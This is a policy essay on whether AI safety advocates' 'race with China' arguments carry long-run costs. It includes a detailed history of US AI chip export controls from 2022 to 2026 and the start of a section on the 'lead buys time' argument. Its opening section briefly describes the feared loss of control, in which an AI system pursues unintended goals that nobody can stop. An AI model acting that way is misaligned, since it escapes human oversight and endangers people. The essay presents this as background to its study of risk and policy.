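# The long-run costs of arguing for AI safety as a way to win a race

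## What competition framing is and how its costs can be judged

Competition framing means arguing for a measure by saying that it helps one's own side beat, or stay ahead of, a named rival. In artificial intelligence (AI) politics, the side is usually the United States, sometimes democracies in general, and the rival is almost always China. AI companies and defence contractors argue this way when they want contracts or lighter regulation. Since about 2018, some people who worry about the dangers of advanced AI have also argued this way for safety measures. Critics worry that advocates who win a measure this way also strengthen the belief that the two sides are in a race, and that this belief then does the advocates more harm than the measure did good.

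### Safety advocates, chips and China

Safety advocates are people and organisations that seek policy mainly to reduce severe risks from advanced AI. Some work in universities and think tanks, others at the companies that build the most capable systems. They fear that someone will use AI to make a pathogen or bring down a power grid. They also fear loss of control, in which an AI system far more capable than its makers pursues a goal they did not intend and nobody can stop it. Current methods of alignment, the work of getting AI systems to do what people want, are still unreliable on today's systems, and advocates doubt they will work on much more capable ones.

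Advocates have often named a race as one cause of the danger. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) devoted a section to the "AI race" and compared it to the nuclear arms race, where taking part could serve a country's short-term interest and still leave humanity worse off. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that building a very powerful system carelessly is quicker than building it carefully. When every party puts a high value on getting there first, alignment work loses time and money, secrecy grows, and the United States and China find it harder to cooperate on safety research that both need. Officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control because falling behind a rival seemed worse. Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of Defense, has made a similar comparison about military AI, saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh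 the risks of imperfect alignment" (quoted by the law professors Arbel and Tokson in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, 2026).

Training and running a frontier model, one of the most capable AI models at a given time, takes a great deal of computing power, or compute. That compute comes from advanced chips, which are made in a few very expensive factories and can be stopped at customs. Ideas about how to build models are harder to control because they spread easily through published papers, departing staff and copying. Governments that want to influence who builds frontier models therefore tend to use export controls, which limit the sale of listed goods, in this case advanced chips and chipmaking tools, to certain countries.

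China is cast as the rival mainly because it and the United States are the two leading countries in AI. In 2017 China's State Council also published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. American defence and technology circles took notice at once, according to *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a critical history from Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy.

### Denial, lead and quality

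Competition framing covers several kinds of argument, and each commits the advocate to something different. For example, an advocate of a rule that AI companies must protect the files that make up a finished model against theft could argue that a Chinese laboratory that steals them gets something it could not have built. The advocate could instead argue that American models are some months ahead, that a theft would wipe out that lead, and that the country needs those months to test its next system properly. A third argument is that banks and foreign governments prefer to buy from companies with good security, so a strict rule helps American firms win customers.

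Denial is the argument that a measure holds the rival back. Chip controls are the leading example. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes them as an attempt to slow China by limiting its access to computing inputs. A country can deny a rival chips without restricting its own AI development, so a senator can fully support chip controls and still oppose every safety rule at home.

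The lead argument holds that a country should get ahead in AI and stay ahead so that it has time to be careful. A country's lead is the time by which its best AI models are ahead of another's, usually given in months. According to the argument, a country well ahead of its rival can use part of its lead for careful testing, which a country level with its rival cannot do without falling behind. The last step is the weakest, because someone has to choose to use the lead this way at a moment when doing so will look like a waste.

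The risk also depends on how the rival behaves. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study that models when states deploy a technology before learning to minimise its risks, finds that a weak or only moderately hostile follower does not use the risky technology unless it catches up. A very hostile follower close behind is willing to cut corners and take risks to gain an advantage. If the model is right, a narrow lead over such a rival is a poor way to stay safe, because the risk both sides share would fall if the rival caught up.

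The quality argument is that safe products win markets. Arbel and Tokson make a version of it. They reject the race and want the United States to sell the most capable, safest and most reliable AI instead. Their version is the mildest of the three because it barely depends on having a rival. Its limit is that customers notice when a system makes mistakes in their accounts, but have much less reason to pay for a small reduction in the chance of a catastrophe that would mostly harm other people.

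Security framing is related to competition framing and easy to confuse with it. It presents an issue as a threat to the state or its people, whether or not there is a rival to outpace. An example is "Criminals could steal this model and use it to attack hospitals." That would be just as true if relations with China were excellent, and it gives nobody a reason to build faster.

Someone can say that states compete over AI without engaging in competition framing. Verity Harding, who directs Cambridge University's AI and Geopolitics Project, accepts in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026) that competition between nations is inevitable, but she thinks calling it an arms race is counterproductive. She objects to something close to the race premise, which is the belief that AI development is a contest between states that one side can win and must not lose.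 That belief assumes that there is something to win and that the winner keeps it, which goes well beyond observing that American and Chinese firms want the same customers.

Arbel and Tokson deny both assumptions. They think the race has no finish line, and they argue that when the leader speeds up, the follower tends to speed up too. When OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, in September 2024, it disclosed little about its methods, yet the Chinese company DeepSeek had its own, R1, four months later. The best reply to them is that an AI system able to improve itself might keep widening a small lead until it became permanent. They doubt this because they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity, but a reasonable person could disagree. According to Transformer, key members of the Biden administration took the possibility of a lasting advantage seriously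 and planned around it.

### Why an advocate might use it anyway

The practical case for competition framing is that it persuades people who are unmoved by other arguments. Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, told Transformer of an "open secret" in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". Sacks is a critic of the rivalry story, so the remark is stronger evidence than it would be from a lobbyist. But it is one person's impression, and it concerns passing measures rather than keeping them in place.

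Opponents of regulation will also bring up China whatever advocates do. When Senator Ted Cruz announced a hearing on AI in May 2025, he said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it rather than burden developers with European-style rules. If advocates refuse to discuss the rivalry, officials will hear only that side of the argument. Anyone who expects the worst dangers within a few years may also reasonably care more about getting protections in place now than about the state of the debate in 2040.

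Then there is the possibility that the race premise is simply correct. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) sets out the reasoning in order to rebut it (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work). Suppose each country ranks the outcomes as follows:

1. It races and the other holds back.
2. Both hold back.
3. Both race.
4. It holds back and the other races.

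Racing is then the better choice whatever the other side does. Both countries therefore race and end up with their third choice, even though their second was available. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If the two governments do rank the outcomes this way, a speech about beating China does little damage, because they would have raced anyway.

The assumed rankings of outcomes are open to question. *Against racing to AGI* argues that racing raises the risk of disaster and makes the opponent more likely to race too, so it may not serve even the racer's own interest. If a country fears disaster enough to prefer joint restraint to racing alone, racing is still its best response to a rival that races, but no longer to one that holds back. Each side's best choice then depends on what it expects the other to do, and talk of a race directly affects those expectations. Arbel and Tokson worry that each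 country's investment looks aggressive to the other, which then invests more, so that believing in a race brings one about. Much of the disagreement over competition framing is about whether the United States and China are in this situation or in one where racing is each country's best choice whatever the other does.

### Signs of a cost, and of a gain

Critics of competition framing predict entrenchment, narrowing and a shortage of durable gains. Each of these leaves traces that an observer can look for.

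Entrenchment means that the race premise becomes harder to question because safety advocates relied on it. One sign would be officials or lobbyists citing safety advocates when they invoke the race against a safety rule. Another would be advocates whose earlier testimony makes it harder for them to propose an agreement with Beijing. A third would be a debate in which people who doubt the premise must first defend their loyalty. Transformer reports that in 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders called for international cooperation on AI regulation at a panel with two Chinese scientists, and conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. The episode suggests that the premise is firmly established, but it doesn't show whether safety advocates helped establish it, and that causal link is hard to prove. Transformer also mentions press reports that Washington and Beijing were considering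 official talks on AI, so the premise has not ruled out every alternative.

Narrowing means that measures that do not help beat the rival lose standing, funding or a place in law. One can look for it by listing what advocates wanted before they took up the argument and checking what remains afterwards. The measures most at risk are those that slow one's own side, above all pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up, without stopping progress entirely. Agreements with the rival and rules that burden domestic companies are also at risk. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) finds that race talk limits regulatory ambition at home and reduces international initiatives to toothless statements of principle. However, its evidence concerns officials and firms who use the race to argue against regulation, and advocates who use it to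 argue for regulation might have a different effect.

Chatham House (2023), the London foreign-policy institute, described a less obvious kind of narrowing, in which governments keep their ethical principles for AI but come to treat them as a means of getting ahead. A safety programme in that position can look healthy for years, but it runs into trouble when someone shows that it slows the country down.

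A durable gain is a safety measure that survives a change of government or of strategy towards the rival. The two changes can happen separately, since a new president may keep the old China policy and a sitting president may make a deal with Beijing. A measure's legal form is an early clue to whether it will last. President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office in 2025, but he would have needed Congress to repeal a statute. Other clues are whether the measure has a regular budget and permanent staff, and whether companies have already paid to comply with it.

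Nobody can observe these results directly, because measuring them requires a comparison with what would have happened if safety advocates had not used the framing. Companies and contractors with far more money than any safety group were promoting the race in the same years, and the premise might have spread just as far without the advocates' help. Advocates are also most likely to invoke China where their other arguments have failed, so a defeat may show only that the measure was already unlikely to pass. A victory may show little about the framing if officials already wanted the measure for their own reasons. Some harms leave no record, such as when an advocate never writes a treaty proposal because it seems hopeless in the current mood. The best available evidence comes from the order of events, from who quoted whom, and from pairs of similar measures that advocates defended in different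 ways.

### Theories that make predictions

Securitization theory, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), explains how an issue leaves ordinary politics. Someone with authority declares that something people value, often the state, faces a threat to its existence. If the relevant audience accepts the claim, leaders can take emergency measures that normal rules would forbid. Until the audience accepts it, the declaration is only an attempt, which the theory calls a securitizing move. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) gives the example of terrorism, which kills far fewer people each year than traffic accidents but has been used to justify mass surveillance and wars.

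The theory predicts that competition framing will become entrenched, because once people accept something as a threat, it is no longer an ordinary subject of debate. The theory also helps explain narrowing. *‘Securitization’ revisited*, a review of the research, distinguishes the entity under threat from the source of the threat. Safety advocates want officials to see advanced AI as the source, but competition framing assigns that role to China and makes American AI something to protect. Officials who accept this framing would naturally turn to emergency measures against China rather than restraints on American developers.

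The theory is vaguer about how to tell whether an audience has accepted a threat, which *‘Securitization’ revisited* criticizes at length. A policy change might be a sign of acceptance, but policies change by degrees. There can also be several audiences. Tony Blair took Britain into Iraq in 2003 with Parliament's formal consent but without public support. Similarly, a vote in Congress for an AI bill framed around competition with China would not show that voters believe there is a race. The theorists behind it distrust securitization in general, and some of their critics think this goes too far, arguing that the climate crisis is grave enough to deserve emergency treatment. Safety advocates who invoke national security can make a similar argument about AI.

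A second theory comes from the history of American civil rights. In *Brown v. Board of Education and the Interest-Convergence Dilemma*, the legal scholar Derrick Bell (1980) asked why the Supreme Court ruled against school segregation in 1954 after a century of challenges. He argued that courts accommodate black Americans' interest in equality only when it converges with the interests of whites. In 1954 one such interest was the Cold War, since segregation embarrassed the United States as it competed with communist countries for the loyalty of newly independent nations. Dudziak (1988), in *Desegregation as a Cold War Imperative*, supported this idea with archival evidence. In its brief in the case, the Justice Department told the Court to view racial discrimination in the context of "the present world struggle between freedom and tyranny". In Dudziak's account, all sides argued in anticommunist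 terms, and segregationists accused civil rights activists of communist ties. By 1980 Bell thought the convergence was fading. The Court had begun to put local control of schools first, and most black children still attended segregated and inferior ones. The lesson for competition framing is that a gain may last only as long as the interest that motivated it, though Dudziak calls the Cold War one critical factor among others, alongside moral conviction and black political pressure.

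The political scientist Eric Patashnik gives a more hopeful account in *Reforms at Risk* (2008). He followed American reforms after Congress had passed them and found that passage did little to ensure that they would last. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 closed loopholes in exchange for lower rates, but it left in place the committees and lobbyists that had produced the loopholes, and new ones soon appeared. Congress deregulated airlines in 1978, and that reform has lasted. The agency that set fares was abolished, new carriers entered the market, and the established ones rebuilt their networks, until hardly anyone with influence wanted the old system back. On this account, whether a reform lasts depends much less on the argument that got it through Congress than on whether it destroys the institutions that could undo it and gives new groups a stake in keeping it.

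If advocates win a measure by invoking China and officials later lose interest in beating China, Bell's theory suggests that the measure will wither. Patashnik's theory allows it to survive if by then it has a staff and a budget, and some companies would lose money if it were repealed.

### The warning of 2018

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) examined the risks of race rhetoric as well as those of an actual race. They warned that a race could encourage people to cut corners on safety and governance and make conflict more likely. They also believed there was still time to choose other ways of talking about AI that would encourage collaboration. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), citing their work, described the danger that race rhetoric would remove considerations that look like "impediments" from research and development altogether.

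Most of the critics' claims can be tested as predictions. If they were right about corner-cutting, officials and companies should have cited the race when they dropped or weakened safety practices. If they were right that impediments disappear, measures that slow developers down should have fared worst, even where advocates won other measures. The prediction about conflict is harder to check because it requires knowing how Beijing interpreted Washington's statements. Their hope about other framings can also be tested, at least roughly. If the race framing has become entrenched, advocates should find it harder to argue for safety without mentioning China in 2026 than in 2018. The strongest evidence against the critics would be a safety measure that advocates won by invoking the race, and that outlasted the government that adopted it without reducing support for pacing or international agreements.

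## Export controls on AI chips

The US controls on chip exports to China, introduced in October 2022, are the longest test of these predictions so far. People worried about catastrophic risk helped design them, and officials defended them as a way to stay ahead. An administration with very different ideas about China then inherited the controls.

### Where the controls came from

Governing AI through its hardware began as a safety idea. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, which is hostile to the policy, traces it to people working on AI alignment, and in particular to a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI in which Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and Jack Clark identified compute as a key factor. The early worry was misuse by anyone, including terrorist groups. According to the article, this concern narrowed to China around 2021 and 2022.

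Meanwhile, China hawks were separately arriving at the same position. In 2019 the first Trump administration put Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip company, on the Entity List, a trade blacklist. Huawei's suppliers got around this by shipping from outside the United States. So in 2020 the administration used the foreign direct product rule, an obscure provision that extends American jurisdiction to goods made anywhere with American tools or know-how. This let it stop TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the most advanced chips, from selling to Huawei. In The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), Chris McGuire said this had shown "we had the regulatory tools to cut the Chinese off".

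McGuire was then leading research at the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up to study how AI could strengthen national security. Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, chaired it. The commission's 2021 report recommended that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands deny by default any licence to sell China advanced chipmaking tools, and that keeping China's chip industry two generations behind become formal policy, according to a Reuters story in The Financial Express, *US panel recommends export 'choke points' to prevent Chinese dominance in semiconductors*.

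The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, was making similar proposals. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophic risks, funded it. CSET's director, Jason Matheny, had researched existential risk at Oxford and also worked at the commission. Three of its scholars, Ben Buchanan, Tarun Chhabra and Saif Khan, co-authored reports calling for tighter control of chips and chipmaking equipment. By 2021 all four, and McGuire, had joined the Biden administration, most of them at the National Security Council or the White House science office. Several former officials told The Wire China that Chhabra became a key architect of the controls. The publication Transformer describes the same network and discloses that its own main funder is Open Philanthropy's successor, so it has little reason to exaggerate the connection.

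That is a lot of influence for a small field, but it is easy to overstate. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, backed the plan, and President Biden told his team to "go for the jugular" in technological competition with China. The officials who spoke to The Wire China described their motives as American leadership in AI and the threat from China's military and chip industry. Even without anyone from CSET, the administration would probably have restricted chipmaking tools, since the previous one had started to. The AI specialists more plausibly made a difference by extending the controls to AI chips, which came later in the planning. Officials wanted that part in force before Chinese companies could buy the H100, a powerful new chip that Nvidia was about to mass-produce.

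### Stated reasons and other reasons

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* on October 7, 2022, citing military and humanitarian reasons. The agency wrote that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and monitor its own citizens. It also noted China's 2030 goal for AI. The rule's background section does not list accidents or loss of control among the reasons.

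Sullivan had been franker about the competition three weeks earlier, in a speech at a Washington think tank. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan (2022) dropped the old standard of staying "a couple of generations ahead" in certain key technologies and called for "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. Officials can tell when a country is two generations behind, but the new standard sets no point at which the lead is large enough to stop extending it.

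Several experts doubt that weapons were the main concern. Chris Miller, who wrote the history *Chip War*, says "the real cause" was the National Security Council's belief that advanced chips would drive progress in AI, according to Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent*. Researchers had found that language models kept improving as developers added data and computing power, so chips looked like the thing to restrict. Dean Ball, a lead writer of President Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan, calls the military rationale "a nice lie people in DC have told themselves". He thinks the controls are about ordinary economic competition, because the Chinese army will get the chips it needs regardless of the rules. But Ball joined the government well after 2022, so his account is better evidence of how the controls work now than of why officials wrote them.

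*Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the controls as half of a strategy that pushes the United States towards AGI. The controls restrict China's supply of compute, while the other half of the strategy expands America's own. For someone afraid of losing control of AI, that expansion is a problem because it speeds up whichever country is in front.

Some officials may well have had safety in mind too. In a conversation published by The Cipher Brief (2024), Buchanan defended the administration's AI policies, from a non-binding "AI Bill of Rights" to the chip controls, as consistent because they were "written by the same people". But officials' private reasons don't bind their successors, and the next administration inherited only the public ones, which were to limit Chinese weapons and maintain a lead.

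### What needs a licence

Under the controls, a company needs a licence from the bureau to send a listed item to China. In 2022 the bureau set a "presumption of denial" for most licence requests, which means that officials refuse them by default. The foreign direct product rule extends the controls to chips that never enter the United States.

A chip's performance determines whether it is on the list. The main measure, total processing performance, is the number of operations a chip can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. A chip that does 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 16,000, about the same as an H100. In 2022 the bureau listed only powerful chips that could also exchange data with other chips very quickly. Nvidia then made versions with slower connections, the A800 and H800, and sold them to China. In October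 2023 the bureau changed the thresholds to cover both chips and extended the licence requirement to the overseas facilities of companies with headquarters in China.

The 2022 rule also covers the machines that print and etch chips, since China could try to make the chips it cannot buy. American citizens and companies need a licence even to support advanced chip production there. But much of the best equipment is Dutch or Japanese. Both governments reluctantly agreed to join the controls in January 2023, with looser rules than Washington wanted. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, later found that foreign toolmakers could still sell billions of dollars of equipment a year to Chinese buyers that American firms could not supply.

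The Biden administration kept adding rules until its last days. In December 2024 it restricted high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, and in January 2025 it issued the AI diffusion framework, which lasted four months. The framework was a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into tiers and was meant to keep most AI data centres in the United States and allied countries. It also controlled the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of some advanced closed models. According to *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, a summary by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, buyers could get the best American models and large clusters of chips if they accepted "certain safety and security mitigations". This was the closest the chip controls came to being a safety measure, because a buyer's access depended partly on how it behaved.

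### How the race came to favour selling chips

Biden's officials reasoned that the United States and China were racing towards AGI, that compute would decide who got there first, and that every chip sold to China therefore helped China. The Trump administration kept the idea of a race but changed what counted as winning.

Some of Trump's advisers did not think AGI was near. Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, dismissed the expectation that it would arrive soon as a harmful distraction that events had "effectively proven wrong". If there is no single invention to reach first, winning has to mean something else, and David Sacks, Trump's AI czar, defined it as a world that runs on American technology instead of China's. By that definition, a worldwide licensing system is an obstacle to winning. "TO WIN THE AI RACE, THE BIDEN AI DIFFUSION RULE MUST GO," Sacks wrote in May 2025. Five days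 later the Commerce Department said it would not enforce the rule and promised a simpler one that "ensures American AI dominance", as quoted in Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*.

At this stage Sacks still wanted to keep advanced chips out of China while winning over customers elsewhere. There is a reasonable case for courting those customers. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the framework at the Defense Department under Biden, concedes that tight restrictions can leave gaps in the market for Chinese companies to fill.

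The last step was to apply the same reasoning to China. In April 2025 the administration had blocked sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia designed to stay under the 2023 thresholds. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied Trump in person, arguing that America was better off if China depended on American chips than if it did without them. The administration reversed itself in July, and in August it agreed to allow the sales in exchange for 15 per cent of the revenue. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, said on television that the aim was to sell China enough for its developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack". Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) treats this remark as the clearest statement of the new policy.

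In December 2025 Trump approved sales of the H200, which computes as fast as the H100 and has more memory. Officials had rushed out the 2022 controls to keep H100s from reaching China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for such chips with case-by-case review. Sales to China may not exceed half of a product's U.S. sales or make American customers wait longer. The bureau called the change necessary "to ensure the national security benefits of U.S. leadership in artificial intelligence", a rationale that could also have been given for the 2022 controls.

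Brookings thinks the argument for selling chips to China may hold if superintelligence is not close, because a short-lived advantage in compute would then matter less than a lasting place in the market. But Chinese officials soon resisted the sales. Lutnick's remark reminded them of the opium trade, and they told developers to avoid the H20. A regulator later banned purchases of Nvidia chips altogether. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) found that H200 sales would help Chinese companies train frontier models in the short term without weakening China's drive to build its own chips. If that is right, the sales would reduce the United States' lead without making China dependent on American chips.

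Nvidia had a commercial reason to talk about American leadership, with or without safety advocates, because China supplied 21 per cent of its revenue in 2022 and 13 per cent in 2024. Still, Huang and Sacks only had to argue that supporters of controls had misunderstood how to win the race. They did not have to persuade anyone that there was no race, or that trade with China was good in itself, which would have been hard in Washington. Supporters of controls have also argued in terms of winning. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, Chhabra, who now speaks for Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, described three races (to the frontier, for global diffusion and for adoption) and said export controls would help in the first two.

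### Bargaining, loopholes and the rule of November 2026

Officials were willing to bargain away other controls besides the H20 ban. In May 2025 the administration restricted exports of chip-design software to punish China for holding back rare earths, then lifted the restriction in July when some shipments resumed. In September it extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by a listed firm. Weeks later it suspended that rule for a year from November 10 (Federal Register, 2025). Beijing had threatened to retaliate, according to David Feith's *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs* (2026). Feith, who strongly supports the controls, ran technology policy at the National Security Council until Trump dismissed him in April 2025.

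Dropping the diffusion framework also created a gap in the controls that apparently nobody intended. The framework had absorbed the 2023 restriction on Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, and the Commerce Department dropped the framework by press release without replacing it. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) considered the legal status of that move a year later. Feith told the Senate that subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore had apparently been able for months to buy servers full of Blackwells, Nvidia's newest generation of chips. On May 31, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued guidance that the 2023 requirement still applied, which Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains to exporters. By September 2025 the bureau had already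 lost at least 30 per cent of the staff who worked on export-control policy and licences, according to The Wire China.

Members of Congress responded by trying to put the controls into law, and by June 2026 the Senate had a package of bills before it. The AI Overwatch Act would write limits on the most capable chips into statute and require the Commerce Department to notify Congress before approving sensitive licences. The MATCH Act would press the Netherlands and Japan to match American rules on chipmaking tools. The Remote Access Security Act would stop Chinese companies from avoiding the controls by renting chips in foreign data centres, and the Chip Security Act would require chipmakers to build in ways to detect diversion. Congress gave the bureau general powers over exports in 2018, but the thresholds and presumptions are agency rules, which a president can change quickly, as the H20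 and H200 decisions show. The bills would address this real weakness.

The administration closed the rental gap itself with a rule in November 2026. A seller now needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre that provides companies based in China, or in another country under an American arms embargo, with more than 12 million points of total processing performance (roughly 760 H100s). Sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need licences too, except when the customer is American-owned. The rule also formally repealed most of the diffusion framework, including the control on model weights. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, describes a long-term expansion of the controls, "albeit in fits and starts", since 2022.

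Politics helped with the timing of the rule. Before its release, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that it could help the department answer its critics. According to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), the rule came out days after Huang stepped down from Nvidia amid reports about his links to an associate at Megaspeed, a company suspected of passing chips to China. The rule's text refers to "advanced Super Intelligence (SI) semiconductors", which is odd because an adviser to the same administration had called imminent AGI a distraction. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), promises both to promote American technology around the world and to keep it from being exploited, so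 spreading the technology and restricting access to it are now both official policy.

### Effects on Chinese computing power

Early expectations were high. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, which compares the controls with those of the Cold War, collects press descriptions of a Chinese chip industry that sanctions had "hobbled" and a Huawei they had "decimated" (*Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025)). Neither description lasted, but the shortage is real. Feith's testimony gathers the main estimates:

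| Measure | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Power of Nvidia's best chips against Huawei's best | 5 to 8 times greater, perhaps 17 times by 2027 |
| American production of AI chips in 2026 | about 6.89 million B300-equivalents |
| Huawei's production in 2026 | 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents |
| Chips smuggled into China through 2025 | 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, median about 660,000 |

The B300 is one of the Blackwells, so the table's last row uses a much smaller unit than the two above it. By these figures, Huawei makes about one or two per cent as much AI computing capacity as American companies do. Its Ascend 950PR, new in 2026, is weaker than the H100 from 2022. The production estimates come from the Institute for Progress, a think tank that has argued against selling China advanced chips, but executives at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek also say a lack of chips holds them back.

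Either side can cite the smuggling estimate from the research group Epoch AI, whose median is about a third of all the computing power in China. In March 2026 federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro, a large server company, over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme to move servers with restricted Nvidia chips through Malaysia. Feith reads the smuggling as a sign that the controls hurt China, because companies wouldn't smuggle chips they could easily make. But it also means that many chips got past the controls for three years, and that Chinese companies have more compute than the production gap suggests.

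The gap between American and Chinese AI models is far smaller than the gap between the two countries' chip industries. DeepSeek released R1 four months after OpenAI's o1, while Huawei was years behind Nvidia. Phenomenal World argues that the controls failed either way. If DeepSeek managed without restricted chips, the controls did not matter, and if it obtained them, the controls did not work. A House committee concluded that DeepSeek had bought Nvidia chips through intermediaries in Singapore. Phenomenal World's argument overlooks the possibility that DeepSeek would have been quicker, or would have had more and better models, with all the chips it wanted. Jack Clark of Anthropic, which supports the controls, said in May 2025 that DeepSeek might become a closer competitor with arbitrarily large amounts of compute, though this is hard to check.

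R1 is also one early case, and the length of a lead depends on many things besides chips. Chinese companies can rent compute abroad. They can also use distillation, which means querying an American model many times and training their own model on its answers. Chip controls don't stop those queries or the spread of good ideas.

China already wanted its own chip industry before the controls, which critics say gave it a reason to build one. It called for self-sufficiency in semiconductors in a 2006 plan, and one toolmaker, Naura, received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021, according to CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*. But CSIS's *Blocking China's Access to AI Chips Matters to U.S. National Security*, which defends the controls, accepts that China "doubled down" after the earlier sanctions on Huawei and another telecoms company, ZTE. American pressure probably sped up a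 programme that already existed. Feith replies that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail without comparable controls to spur it on, so selling it chips would not have kept it dependent. That is a good answer to Lutnick, but it does less to show that the controls will hold once Chinese toolmakers catch up.

The controls also harmed industries other than chipmaking, because China responded by restricting rare earths and critical minerals that many industries use. Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* attributes this response to how many technologies were being protected under a policy meant to cover only a few. Beijing later used its restrictions as leverage against the controls themselves.

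Defenders of the controls therefore have the stronger argument about the quantity and quality of chips. The more important question is how far the shortage has set back Chinese models, and the answer is much less clear.

### Safety as distinct from advantage

An export control can make the United States stronger without making anyone safer. The best safety argument for the chip controls is that they have limited the number of developers with enough compute to build the most dangerous systems. While alignment remains unreliable, fewer attempts mean fewer chances of disaster, whatever one thinks of the American government. If *Safety Not Guaranteed* is right that a hostile follower takes risks only when it is close behind, a large gap would also make the follower less reckless, though a gap of a few months would not. Whether American developers would use a longer lead to be more careful is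 a separate question.

The controls do little against misuse, because they restrict who can train a large model but place no conditions on its release. The Cairo Review notes that DeepSeek released some models without the guardrails against chemical, biological and nuclear misuse that American companies such as Anthropic prioritise. Fewer chips may delay the next such model, but once it is released, a terrorist could download it and would not need a data centre in China to use it.

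The system for enforcing export controls might turn out to be more useful for safety than the restrictions themselves. Exporters now have to ask who their customers are and who uses their chips remotely, and Congress may require chips that can reveal diversion. A government that wanted to monitor large training runs anywhere, or to verify a treaty, would need much the same tools. For now, they are used to look for Chinese customers. Under the H200 rule, independent American laboratories must test samples from every shipment to check that the chips are no faster than the seller declared, but nobody has to test the models that the buyer trains on them.

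Feith's testimony also shows that support for export controls can be entirely separate from support for safety rules at home. Asked, in effect, whether the controls conflict with light regulation of American developers, he answers no: "We would not have sold rockets to the Soviet Union." He cites Anthropic's Mythos, a model with powerful hacking abilities, as a reason to deny China the chips to build one like it, whereas safety advocates would see it as a reason to supervise its maker.

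The Cairo Review goes further and says that the controls have blocked an international safety regime, which cannot work without China. It gives little evidence that such a regime would have formed without the controls. Its author watched China present a new AI safety institute in Paris in February 2025, more than two years after the controls began, so contact had not stopped. Still, it is harder to ask a government to cooperate on AI safety while trying to stop it from building advanced AI.

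The controls made it official doctrine that AI development is a race, and others then used that premise to argue against the controls. Hawks and chip companies already held the premise, though, and needed little help from safety advocates. The controls also narrowed compute governance from a check on any dangerous developer to a check on Chinese ones, and the model-weight control and most of the framework around it are gone. Defenders can fairly point out that the ban on selling China the best chips has outlasted a change of government and four years of bargaining, but it is still an agency rule that a president can trade away.

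## The argument that a lead over China buys time for safety

Chip controls can slow China down, but that makes nobody safer unless the leading country uses the extra time well. Safety advocates who argue for a lead expect it to. For them to be right, a country must be able to build a lead, keep it and know roughly how long it is. It must then use some of the lead to proceed more cautiously. Its effort to get ahead also must not make its rival speed up, because that would use up the time it gained.

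### Aschenbrenner, Amodei and Anthropic

Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, made the argument in *Situational Awareness*, a long essay that was read in Washington. He predicted that AI would soon automate AI research and that this would quickly produce superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. In the chapter *The free world must prevail*, he compared a lead of one to three years in superintelligence to the American advantage in the 1991 Gulf War, when the US-led coalition lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks.

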